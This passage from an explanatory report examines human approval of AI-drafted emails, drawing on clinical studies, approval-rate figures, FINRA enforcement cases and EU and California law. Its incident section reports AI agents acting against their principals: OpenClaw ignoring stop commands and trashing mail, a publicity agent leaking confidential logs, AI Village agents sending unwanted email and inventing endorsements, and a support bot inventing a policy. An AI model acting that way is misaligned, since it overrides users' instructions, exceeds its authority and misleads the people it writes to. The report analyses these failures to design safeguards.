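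Suppose a 500-character draft offers a customer a $40 refund and the reviewer corrects it to $80. If similarity is one minus the edit distance divided by the length of the longer text, the score is 0.998, so correcting a serious error counts as almost no change. If a second reviewer leaves the wrong amount in and adds 300 characters of apology, the score falls to 0.625 and the reply counts as different. A manager who looked only at these scores would think the second reviewer had been more careful.

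Seegmiller's measure compares meaning instead of characters, but it doesn't weigh how much each difference matters. In one of Dartmouth's examples, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux was worried about constant nausea. The AI suggested that the drug might require her to adjust her diet, whereas a physician asked whether she might be pregnant. Missing that question counts against a draft no more than missing any other sentence.

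#### Drafts that nobody edits

It is hard to tell whether a reviewer left a draft unedited because it was correct or because they didn't read it. For example, in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, a study of software that listens to appointments and writes the notes, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 143 of 960 notes (14.9%) unedited. The physician who edited least changed 1.9% of the words on average, and the one who edited most changed 69.3%.

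It seems unlikely that all 143 notes were free of errors, because two tools of this kind made nearly three errors per note in the simulation by Biro and Ratwani's team. That rate can't be applied to these notes, since the simulation tested other tools in artificial conditions. Differences between medical specialties explain some of the spread among physicians, and habit may explain some of the rest.

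A company could have someone check a sample of sent emails from the reviewers who edit AI drafts least and those who edit them most. If the light editors' emails contain no more faults than the heavy editors', the drafts they received were probably good enough, or the heavy editors were mostly changing the style.

#### Time logs

A time log can sometimes show that a reviewer didn't read a draft properly, such as when they approve a 150-word reply five seconds after opening it. But a gap of three minutes doesn't show that they read it, since they may have been on the phone.

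Researchers usually remove very long times to exclude interruptions. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues dropped messages where the clinician took more than ten minutes to start a reply or more than six to write it, about 4% in each case. This is sensible for estimating typical working time, but it may also remove reviews in which the clinician checked the draft against the patient's record, which are the ones a company worried about faults would most want to know about.

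None of these deployments reported how many faults remained in the replies patients received, and more studies of the same kind wouldn't fill this gap. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, most of which used simulated or de-identified messages. In the live pilots, adoption was low, drafts nearly always needed editing, and time savings were inconsistent.

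### Customer service and approval rates

No published study of this kind seems to cover AI drafts in customer-service email. The closest figures, from the developers of the customer-service agent described in *Helping Customers in Distress*, measure how well it handed conversations to people, not what support workers did with its drafts.

Support companies should be able to collect such data easily, because their software already records approvals, edits and rejections. Their results would probably differ from the hospitals', because clinicians can ignore a draft and write their own reply, while a support reviewer has to act on every held draft in the queue. A support team's use rate could therefore be close to 100% even if its reviewers liked the drafts no better than the clinicians did.

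The best-known approval figure comes from programming. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93% of the permission prompts they saw. The prompts ask for consent to actions such as running a command or changing a file. People often cite high approval rates as proof that users click without reading, but very different behaviour can produce the same 93%. In the table below, all the figures apart from the approval rate are invented:

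| Out of 1,000 requests | Bad requests | Bad requests refused | Good requests refused | Approval rate | Bad requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect review | 70 | 70 | 0 | 93% | 0 |
| Refusing at random | 70 | 5 | 65 | 93% | 65 |
| Many bad requests, weak review | 200 | 70 | 0 | 93% | 130 |

To tell these cases apart, Anthropic would need to know which requests users should have refused. Hossain had that information in an experiment where volunteers, with the short description on the screen, approved 92% of legitimate requests and 55% of unsafe ones. If one request in 20 had been unsafe, they would have approved 90% of requests overall, a rate similar to Claude Code's, while still approving more than half of the unsafe ones.

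A high approval rate shows that most prompts don't change what the agent does, which is a fair reason to look for kinds of request that software could allow without asking. The prompts may still be useful, because stopping one disastrous command in a thousand could justify the other 999 interruptions. The rate excludes people who have switched the prompts off.

The 93% figure from programming is a poor forecast for email because an email reviewer sees the whole message once, instead of approving dozens of small steps, and can often edit it. Companies should report edited drafts separately. If they count them as approvals, a reviewer who corrects every draft will have the same approval rate as one who corrects none.

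### Heavy editing and missed faults

In the hospital logs, clinicians rejected or rewrote most drafts, while the physicians in Biro's study missed about two thirds of the faulty drafts they reviewed. These results are compatible because a clinician can shorten a draft, remove an "overly nice" sentence and add the date of the next appointment without noticing that the draft gives the wrong advice. Several physicians in Biro's study edited a faulty draft but left the fault in.

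Another difference is that Biro's physicians worked from the draft each time, whereas the hospital clinicians could start from a blank page and did so for most messages outside Groningen. A fault in an unused draft can reach a patient only if the clinician reads the draft and repeats its mistake. Low use may therefore have protected patients even if the hospital clinicians were no better than Biro's physicians at finding faults.

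Suppose the support workers in the example mailbox could also ignore drafts, and used 20% of the 1,000 they got each day. If they were as likely to use faulty drafts as good ones, they would start replies from 10 of the 50 faulty drafts. If they caught one third of those, about seven would go out, compared with 33 if they used every draft. They would have to write the other 800 replies themselves, which would take 80 hours at six minutes each, and they would make some mistakes of their own.

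Few companies would buy a drafting tool on those terms, so managers will want the use rate to rise. At a use rate of 80%, the workers would start from 40 faulty drafts and send about 27 without correcting the fault. Better drafts could offset this, because fewer would be faulty. But if use rises only because managers set a target for it, the drafts will be no better and workers will send more uncorrected faults.

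## What reported incidents show

In the hospital pilots, a clinician had to send each AI draft before it could reach a patient. Most of the best-known public incidents involve agents that could act on their own and were restricted only by a written instruction.

### OpenClaw and the lost instruction

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, to look through her inbox and suggest what it would archive or delete. Willison (2026), a developer who reproduced her posts on his blog, quotes her as telling it "don't action until I tell you to".

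The agent had begun running commands on Yue's mailbox, and at 6 p.m. she asked it what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent carried on. In one comment in her screenshot, it described a "nuclear option" of trashing everything older than 15 February that wasn't on its list of emails to keep. Yue couldn't stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini hosting it and killed all its processes.

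Yue says the agent lost her instruction to wait during compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long session reaches that limit, the agent program compresses the earlier conversation and continues from the shorter version. Yue had used the same workflow on a small test inbox for weeks without trouble, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. TechCrunch's *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* suggests that the agent may then have gone back to its instructions for the test inbox.

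Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, and that she also wondered whether she had missed one. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* reports that when she asked the agent whether it remembered being told to wait, it answered, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." This doesn't really contradict her account, because her question had just restated the rule, and a model's later explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence in any case.

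None of the nine failures strictly occurred, because the agent trashed and archived emails but sent none. The closest match is the ninth, in which a message never reaches the approval gate. The approval rule existed only as a sentence in the conversation, and a mail service that enforced it in code would have refused the agent's commands.

The stop commands had the same weakness because they were also messages to the agent. A stop button for an email agent has to cut off its mailbox access without relying on the agent to stop itself.

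Afterwards, the agent wrote the approval rule into its memory file. The rule is less likely to be lost there during compaction, but the model can still fail to follow it.

Yue's weeks of success show that a trial proves little if the test mail is easier than the real mail. Nylas's minimum of 14 days without a bad draft would not have exposed this problem on a small inbox. A better test would give the agent more mail than it can hold at once and check that it still can't act without approval.

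### The publicity agent

In March 2026 a reporter at the news site Semafor received a pitch from Gaskell, an AI agent running on OpenClaw with a model from Anthropic. Gaskell was promoting a technology networking event that seven agents were organising under three human overseers. The reporter asked whether other journalists had been offered the same "exclusive", and they had.

The reporter then asked the agent to name the journalists, and it declined, saying that media lists were confidential. When the reporter asked for the raw logs of its actions instead, the agent gave the names and some of the email exchanges.

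This is one of the better-supported cases because the reporter saw the emails first-hand. There is less evidence that a second agent placed a £1,426 catering order without approval and lost its email access as a result. That claim comes from Gaskell's disclosures, and Semafor doesn't quote Khubair Nazir, the 19-year-old student behind the project, on the order. Nazir did tell Semafor that the technology was very new and that the agents couldn't tell public conversations from private ones.

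If the order happened as described, it was an unauthorised promise. The words "without approval" suggest someone expected to be asked, but evidently nothing forced the agent to ask. Revoking the agent's email access was a stronger response than instructing it to behave differently, but that happened after the order.

The repeated exclusive was a violation only in light of the earlier pitches, so a gate would have helped only if it showed the reviewer those pitches. The leaked logs would have been much easier to catch, because anyone who opened that reply would have seen other journalists' correspondence in it. A list of permitted recipients would not have stopped the leak, because the agent was supposed to be writing to this reporter.

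### AI Village

AI Village is a public experiment run by the non-profit Sage, in which several AI agents pursue open-ended goals, each with its own computer and Google Workspace account. On 22 December 2025 the operators asked ten agents to perform as many acts of kindness as they could by the end of the week. An act counted only if the recipient confirmed they appreciated it. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the project's own page, reports that the agents sent hundreds of unsolicited emails of appreciation to developers and educators.

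On Christmas Day, Claude Opus 4.5 sent a thank-you email to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go, without any person reviewing it. Pike responded furiously in public. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, reconstructed the incident from the logs of the project running the model. Over several short sessions, Claude found Pike's address, typed the recipient, the subject and six paragraphs of thanks, and clicked Send about six minutes after reporting that it had the address. It then confirmed that Gmail had displayed "Message sent" and that the sent folder had grown from 58 to 59 emails.

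The facts in the email seem to be right, and it reached the intended person. The problem was that Pike didn't want it. A reviewer who checked only for factual errors and wrong addresses would have approved it, and might have approved the next hundred as well. To catch the problem, the reviewer would have had to consider whether the agent should be contacting Pike at all. Willison argues that a human should always make that decision.

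Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes an earlier two-week period in which the project's Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Most of the emails contained false claims. The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

Many of the false claims began after the charity Heifer International politely declined to use a benefits-screening tool that the agents had built. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool. Tens of emails later, Claude Opus 4.1 was writing that Heifer was deploying it globally, even though Opus's notes still contained the refusal. A reviewer who could see Heifer's reply would have caught the error immediately, but one who saw only the outgoing email would have had no particular reason to doubt it.

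In a second batch, about a puzzle game, some agents were accurate at first but began making things up after five to ten emails. A company that reviews an agent's first few messages and then lets it continue alone may therefore be reviewing its most accurate ones. A random sample from the whole run would be more representative.

On 26 December, after complaints that included a one-word reply of "Stop" from Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, the operators updated the agents' prompt to tell them not to send unsolicited email. They also messaged the agents with the same instruction. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, conceded that they probably should have done this earlier, when the agents began writing to charities. According to *When AI Kindness Feels Like Spam*, published by the email-industry site emailexpert, a review of the agents' activity confirmed the change.

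According to AI Digest, the agents did stop, but a Claude model wrote that summary, and it carries a warning about possible mistakes. The new rule was still an instruction to the model, the kind of control that failed Yue two months later. Willison first thought the operators should have disabled the email accounts. He then realised that an agent with a browser could sign up for free webmail elsewhere, so the operators would have needed the instruction anyway. Email sent by a route outside the gate gets no review, and other routes are easier to overlook. *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?* (Heaton, 2026) discusses one of them, a chatbot feature that emails customers a transcript.

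The same day, several agents built a web form for people to request help and emailed Binksmith for approval. They spent the afternoon checking Gmail while they waited for his consent, but he never answered, and they left notes for the next day. The approval request worked as intended, but the process lacked a reviewer.

### Cursor's invented policy

In April 2025 some customers of Cursor, which makes AI programming software, found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. One wrote to support. The reply, signed "Sam", said that a subscription covered only one device as a security measure. Customers who read about this online were angry, and several announced they were cancelling.

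Cursor co-founder Michael Truell publicly confirmed that the company had no such policy and attributed the reply to an AI support bot. He apologised and said Cursor would label AI-written replies to support email.

This was a case of wrong content, the first of the nine failures. Truell described AI responses as a first filter for support email, which suggests that nobody approved this one. An experienced support worker would have recognised the policy as invented, but a new one might have struggled, because confirming that a policy doesn't exist takes longer than looking up one that does.

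A reviewer might have recognised the complaints as early signs of a fault in Cursor's change to how it handled login sessions, as well as correcting the false policy. The policy made the fault look intentional, so a customer who believed it would have had no reason to pursue the complaint. Labelling replies as AI-generated gives customers reason to be more sceptical, but it would not stop the next invented policy from reaching them.

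### The alleged email to the FBI

In September 2026 a post on X drew attention to a Reddit user who said ChatGPT had emailed the FBI from their Gmail account without permission. Screenshots appeared to show a ChatGPT reply acknowledging that it had searched the account for FBI contacts, written a message and sent it. The original Reddit post has since disappeared. Hindustan Times, which reported the claim in *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online*, could not verify it, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have commented publicly.

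TechRadar's test with Gmail showed that ChatGPT can do more than chat, contrary to one sceptic's objection. OpenAI's service notices also refer to "write actions" in connected workplace apps that administrators can turn on or off. ChatGPT's ability to send email doesn't show that it sent this email.

The screenshots would be weak evidence even if they were genuine, since a chatbot may apologise for something simply because the user has accused it. Better evidence would be the message in the account's sent folder, along with ChatGPT's record of the action and the user's permission settings. Those could show whether the software skipped the confirmation, the user had switched it off, or the user clicked "Allow" and forgot. Only the first would be a failure of the gate. For now, the case shouldn't count as evidence for any of these explanations.

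### Emails that people misdirect

People make sending errors even when no AI is involved. In the UK Information Commissioner's Office's published figures on personal-data breaches reported by organisations, data emailed to the wrong recipient is regularly the most common type apart from cyber attacks. Australia's privacy regulator also regularly finds that misdirected email is the most common type of breach caused by human error.

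These figures count only breaches that organisations noticed and reported, and nobody knows how many emails those organisations sent. We therefore can't use them to work out whether people or agents misdirect email more often. They do show that employees sometimes pick the wrong name from a list, so a company shouldn't hold its agent to a standard of no errors. The fair comparison is between the agent with its gate and the same staff writing the same emails, with both sets checked in the same way.

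Approval gates can help human senders too. In 2021 the UK's Ministry of Defence let every recipient of an email see the addresses of 245 Afghans who were seeking relocation. It later required a second member of staff to check any email from the relocation team to several outside recipients before it went out.

An employee who sends a customer's invoice to the wrong address has usually made one mistake, but an agent with a mistaken goal can keep acting on it all day. In its summary, AI Digest counted 157 "acts" of kindness by Christmas Day. An hourly limit like Nylas's would reduce that kind of harm even if no reviewer noticed the problem.

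### Why incidents don't give a failure rate

The Heifer emails, a single well-documented case, show that agents can present a refusal as an endorsement while the refusal is still in their notes. To estimate how often this happens, we would need to know how many comparable emails agents sent and how many of the faulty ones were discovered.

A count of public reports could be misleading, as the example mailbox shows. At a catch rate of one third, about 37 faulty emails go out each day, or roughly 9,250 over 250 working days, compared with 12,500 without any review. If one in 5,000 of these emails led to a public report (an invented figure), a company with a gate would average about two reports a year, and a company without one would average two or three. That difference is too small to tell from the reports which company reviewed its mail.

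Publicity also depends on who is affected. Yue's job made her story especially attractive to journalists, and the best-known complaints about AI Village came from famous programmers. Most of the other recipients didn't reply, so it is unclear whether they were pleased, annoyed or unaware of the email. Willison could reconstruct Pike's case only because AI Village publishes its agents' activity. Outsiders normally have no such record of a company's support mailbox.

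Incident databases have these gaps and add some of their own. The accounts of Yue's case differ even on what happened to the emails:

| Account | What happened to the emails | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's message to Yue | It trashed and archived hundreds | The agent's own statement |
| OECD monitor | The agent deleted hundreds | AI-generated summary of news coverage |
| AI Incident Database | The agent reportedly tried to delete emails | One Business Insider article |
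| TechCrunch | Not independently verified | Yue's public posts |

The monitor belongs to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, and lists the event as *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026). The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) covers the same event but dates from 18 June, nearly four months later, so a count of that database made in the spring would have missed it. The OECD's monitor also includes hazards that haven't caused harm. One entry, *Anthropic's Claude AI Gains Autonomous Gmail Email Sending, Raising Potential Risks* (2026), concerns the launch of a product feature. According to the entry, no incident had been reported, so treating every entry as a failure would wrongly include that launch.

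Successful reviews are missing from all these sources. In the example mailbox, reviewers stop about 13 faulty drafts a day, more than 3,000 a year. Customers never see those drafts, so they can't complain about them, and the company has little reason to publish its AI's mistakes.

Failed reviews are also hard to see. None of the cases above clearly involves a person who read a faulty email and approved it, although the physicians in Biro's study approved most of the faulty drafts they were given. A support worker who accepts a wrong draft usually sends it under their own name, so it looks to the customer like an ordinary human mistake. If the email exposes personal data, the company may well report it to the regulator as human error.

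## What rules and enforcement records say about email review

Public incidents rarely show a person approving a faulty email, but the disciplinary records of US brokerage firms do. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) writes and enforces rules for these firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It required people to review the firms' email long before language models could write email, and it publishes summaries of the cases in which review failed.

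### Approval before sending and review afterwards

FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public* requires something very like an approval gate. If a written message goes to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days, it is a retail communication, and a registered principal (a supervisor with a FINRA qualification) must approve it before the firm uses it. Exceptions include messages that neither recommend an investment nor promote the firm's products or services.

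Under FINRA's rules, a message to 25 or fewer retail investors is correspondence, which the firm may review after sending. If our customer with two charges had written to her broker, the reply would have gone to one person, so the rules wouldn't have required anyone to review it first.

FINRA's *3110. Supervision* requires firms to have written procedures for finding complaints, customer instructions, and anything involving money or securities in correspondence. A principal can delegate some of the review but remains responsible for it. A firm that doesn't review all correspondence before sending it must also train its staff, document the training, and check that they follow the procedures.

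Many firms use software that compares each email with a list of suspicious words and phrases, called a lexicon, and sends the matches to a reviewer. Some firms add a random sample. The reviewer marks each email as compliant or escalates it. FINRA accepts this kind of screening but holds the supervisor responsible for deficiencies in the screening criteria, according to Bond Case Briefs' *SEC OKs FINRA's New Supervisory Rules* (2014). A firm therefore can't excuse a missed email by saying the software didn't flag it.

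Figures in FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) give some idea of how often reviewers approve noncompliant communications. Firms file certain retail communications with FINRA, and a principal must approve each one before the firm files it. From 2023 to 2025, FINRA's staff reviewed 172,898 communications that firms had already started using and found 10% noncompliant. Among 4,501 that firms filed before first use, 24% were noncompliant. For firms in their first year of filing, the figure was 69% (889 of 1,295).

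FINRA's staff found fault with more than 17,000 communications that a qualified person had already approved. The figures don't show what share of faulty drafts principals caught, because nobody counted the drafts they corrected or rejected before filing. Investment advertising must also meet detailed content standards, so some of these faults may be missing explanations rather than false statements. Still, approval by a qualified person clearly left many faults for a second reader to find. New firms may do worse because their principals, their writers or both are inexperienced.

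### Emails that never reached a reviewer

The firms in the cases below generally settled without admitting or denying FINRA's findings.

In 2013, FINRA fined LPL Financial $7.5 million and ordered it to set up a $1.5 million fund for affected customers. According to FINRA's *LPL to Pay $9 Million for Systemic Email Failures*, the firm's email systems failed at least 35 times between 2007 and 2013. Over four years, LPL didn't supervise 28 million emails from representatives who worked as independent contractors under their own business names. It also lost access to hundreds of millions of emails while moving to a cheaper archive, and 80 million of them became corrupted.

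LPL had grown faster than its systems. It told FINRA it had discovered the unsupervised emails in June 2011, but some of its staff had information that would have revealed the problem as early as 2008. More careful reading would not have helped, because the reviewers never had these emails.

In an October 2025 case closer to customer support, FINRA fined Ally Invest Securities $850,000 for failing to preserve about 22.6 million messages to and from customers and to review at least 521,000 communications on time, according to ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA Hits Ally Invest Securities With $850K Fine Over Emails* (2025). The failures lasted from 2016 to 2022.

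InvestmentNews' *FINRA fines Ally Invest $850k over recordkeeping failures* reports that Ally had to review messages in about 120 group mailboxes and a customer-service program. Its procedures didn't require staff to connect all of them to the software that chose messages for review, or describe how to check the connections. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Fines Firm for Deleting Electronic Communications Records* doesn't name the firm but gives the same figures. It traces the lost messages to coding errors and technical failures, including a copying feature that was deleted during a move to a new archive. The firm had already been warned about similar supervisory failures, but it reported these problems itself before regulators found them.

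A company with an approval gate could make the same mistake by opening a second support address and forgetting to connect it to the gate. The reviewers' queue would look normal. To find the unreviewed emails, someone would have to compare the number of emails the mail service sent with the number that passed through the gate.

### Poor flags and too few readers

FINRA's 2017 case against Raymond James Financial Services, in which the firm paid $2 million, concerned emails that the firm had captured. FINRA found that the firm's lexicon wasn't reasonably designed to detect misconduct that the firm should have expected from its own disciplinary history. Raymond James also gave the review team too few people and resources, even as email volume grew. It left some staff who serviced customer accounts out of the review and didn't apply the full lexicon to about 1,300 representatives in branches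 with their own email servers.

The firm had concentrated on reducing false positives, the harmless emails that the software flags by mistake and that take up reviewers' time. A shorter lexicon can reduce false positives but also miss more misconduct. The firm didn't periodically test how well its lexicon worked, so it had no good way of telling whether this had happened.

Smaller firms have made cruder errors. Vigilant's *Failure of Properly Implementing WSPs* (2024) describes an unnamed firm that used its own name as a keyword, although the name appeared in almost every email. The firm reviewed 0.26% of its emails over about four years. At that rate, a reviewer would read two or three of the example mailbox's 1,000 emails each day and find a faulty one about every eight working days.

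At another firm, Wilson-Davis, a reviewer read 100 random emails one week and messages containing any of 24 search terms the next, according to the settlement quoted in BrokeAndBroker's *Sonny Corleone At the Toll Booth*. FINRA objected that 100 emails wasn't a reasonable share of the firm's email and that the selection ignored which people and departments had written the messages. How useful a sample of 100 is might depend on the size of the mailbox.

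According to FX News Group's *FINRA fines Landolt Securities for deficient supervision of electronic communications*, the firm paid a $25,000 fine. It hadn't written down who should review emails or how often, and it hadn't given reviewers reasonable guidance on what to do when they found a problem.

### Reviewers who passed misleading emails

The case most like Biro's experiment, in which physicians approved faulty drafts, was settled in April 2026. A representative at Great Point Capital in Chicago sent retail customers more than a thousand emails with misleading, exaggerated or otherwise improper statements about private investments. Dozens of the emails falsely called him an investment banker. FINRA (2026) found that supervisory staff had marked all of the emails "compliant" without escalating or investigating them.

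FindKnowDo's *Firm Settles FINRA Charges for Manipulative Trading and Misleading Emails* reports that the software flagged 130 of the emails, a figure that FINRA's summary leaves out, and that the reviewers passed all 130. It doesn't name the firm, but the facts and the fine match FINRA's. If that figure is right, the software sent at most 13% of the misleading emails to a person.

Better reading could have achieved more than the 13% suggests, because one man wrote all the emails and escalating one might have exposed the rest. The failures lasted from May 2019 to February 2022, according to FX News Group's *FINRA imposes $250k fine on Great Point Capital for alleged rule violations*, and the firm acted only after a regulator's request led it to investigate. The $250,000 fine also covers poor monitoring of trades, so it doesn't show how much FINRA penalized the firm for the email failures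 alone.

FINRA doesn't explain why the reviewers approved the emails. They may have hurried, trusted a colleague, or not known which titles the representative's registration allowed him to use. Automation bias about the writing can't be the reason, because a person wrote the emails.

Some principals at MCAP, a New York firm, reviewed their own emails, so the firm failed to properly review thousands of messages over about seven years. FINRA's rules forbid supervisors from supervising themselves unless the firm's size or the supervisor's seniority makes it unavoidable and the firm documents why. An AI workflow has a similar weakness if the model that wrote a draft also decides whether the draft needs a reviewer.

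Like the public incidents, these cases show how review fails but not how often, because FINRA's disciplinary summaries leave out firms that reviewed their email well. The fines also don't reliably indicate how much harm was done, since FINRA sometimes reduces them for small firms and often combines several violations in one settlement.

### FINRA on AI-written messages

FINRA holds firms responsible for their communications whether a person or an AI model wrote them. A chatbot's messages can be correspondence or retail communications, depending on who receives them. A reply to one customer can go out without anyone reading it first, but if a model sends the same promotional paragraph to 26 retail customers in a month, the firm may need a principal's approval beforehand. Regulatory Notice 26-14 acknowledges that firms find this requirement hard to apply to AI-written messages, partly because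 of their speed and volume.

The notice therefore proposes to drop mandatory prior approval of retail communications. Each firm would write its own procedures and decide which kinds of message a principal must approve before use. It would have to consider, among other things, the product's complexity, whether the message makes a recommendation, the preparer's qualifications, and any problems found in earlier reviews. This is a routing rule, although FINRA doesn't call it one. Comments closed on 11 September 2026, and the SEC would have to approve a final version.

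FINRA expects no material loss of investor protection from the change. Its filing data can't settle this, because they show that many faults remain after a principal's approval, which makes approval look less valuable, but they don't show how many faults approval prevented. Firms could still have a principal approve everything.

FINRA also allows AI tools to help with review, provided that firms vet, test and monitor them. The Raymond James case suggests that firms should test these tools for missed messages as well as false alarms.

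FINRA has issued guidance on AI agents but no separate rule. Its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report*, published in December 2025, lists the risks that agents may act without human validation and approval or exceed their intended authority. It suggests that firms track what agents do and consider where a person should oversee them.

### "Read and reviewed" in California

California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies to clinics, hospitals and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters. An email must begin with a prominent notice that AI generated it, and must explain how to reach a person. Neither is required if a licensed or certified healthcare provider has "read and reviewed" the message.

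The exemption gives clinics a reason to have an approval gate, but the statute doesn't define reading or reviewing, set a minimum time, or require a record. A physician who reads a draft and misses a dangerous omission has apparently still satisfied the exemption. The logs could be identical to those of a physician who clicks "send" without reading, which doesn't satisfy it.

FINRA's supervision rule is more specific and requires the record to identify the reviewer, the message, the date, and any action the firm took on a significant problem. Under the rule, "Merely opening a communication is not sufficient review." But if the reviewer finds no problem, the record need only show who reviewed which message and when, so someone who just opened the email and clicked "compliant" could produce the same record.

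A California clinic that leaves out the AI notice would be wise to keep at least as much evidence of review as FINRA requires, since it may later have to show that a licensed person read the message. AB 3030 doesn't cover appointments, billing or other administrative matters, so under that law a clinic could send an AI-written reply about a double charge without a reviewer or a notice.

### When European law requires a person

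Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or override its output, and stop it. High-risk uses include ranking job applicants and judging people's creditworthiness, but drafting ordinary support email isn't listed as one.

Whether a system is high-risk depends more on what it decides than on whether it writes email. If an AI model ranks applicants and then drafts their rejections, the ranking is the high-risk part, and a reviewer who checks only the tone of the rejections isn't overseeing the ranking.

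These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start for most listed uses in August 2026, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by the National Law Review in July 2026, reports that the EU has moved the high-risk dates to 2 December 2027 and, for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, 2 August 2028.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. An automated loan refusal would probably have such effects, but an AI reply about a $40 refund rarely would.

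A company can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having a person approve whatever the software proposes. Guidelines that the EU's data protection regulators adopted in 2018 require meaningful involvement by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. A reviewer who can edit the wording of a loan refusal but can't grant the loan would lack the required authority.

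In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's decisions to deactivate several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the decisions, but the court found that their involvement seemed little more than symbolic, partly because Uber hadn't shown what qualifications and knowledge they had. A log of the reviewers' names and decision times wouldn't have shown this either.

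### Who answers for a wrong reply

Most support email falls outside these rules, but a company can still be liable for what its software tells customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling, which the airline's policy didn't allow. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay the customer about C$812, including interest and fees.

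The tribunal's decision doesn't bind other courts, and the case involved a website chatbot rather than email. But its reasoning would fit an AI-written email fairly well, because the tribunal asked whether the airline had taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Approval by a trained reviewer with the right records might help a company show such care, but the company would be just as responsible for the reply.

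### What an approval log proves

Suppose our customer disputes the email that denied her second charge, and the company produces a log entry showing that Ana approved the reply at 10:42. If the system has approval binding and the agent couldn't alter the log, the company can also show that the customer received exactly the version Ana approved.

The log shows only that someone using Ana's account approved it. At MCAP, a former principal used a colleague's user ID and password to submit forms to FINRA, which made the colleague appear responsible for more than 75 forms that the principal had handled. Separate logins and a second security check make this less likely.

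Other records can provide some evidence that Ana read the email:

| Record | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Draft open for three minutes | She had time to read it | Whether she was at her desk |
| Payment record opened before approval | She could have compared the charges | Whether she noticed that it was incomplete |
| Refund amount corrected | She read that part of the draft | Whether she checked anything else |
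| Written reason for approving | She considered the point she mentions | Whether she pasted in a standard phrase |

As with the hospital logs, a very short review time can show that she didn't read the draft properly, but even a long review doesn't prove that she did.

None of these records shows that Ana understood the email. She might read every word and still believe the payment record, as many careful people would. Rechecked samples and planted drafts show how well the company's reviewers do in general, but for a single old email, the company may never be able to establish more than who clicked and when.

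A log can also be evidence against the company that keeps it. Great Point's reviewers had marked the misleading emails as compliant, so the firm couldn't easily claim that nobody had seen them.
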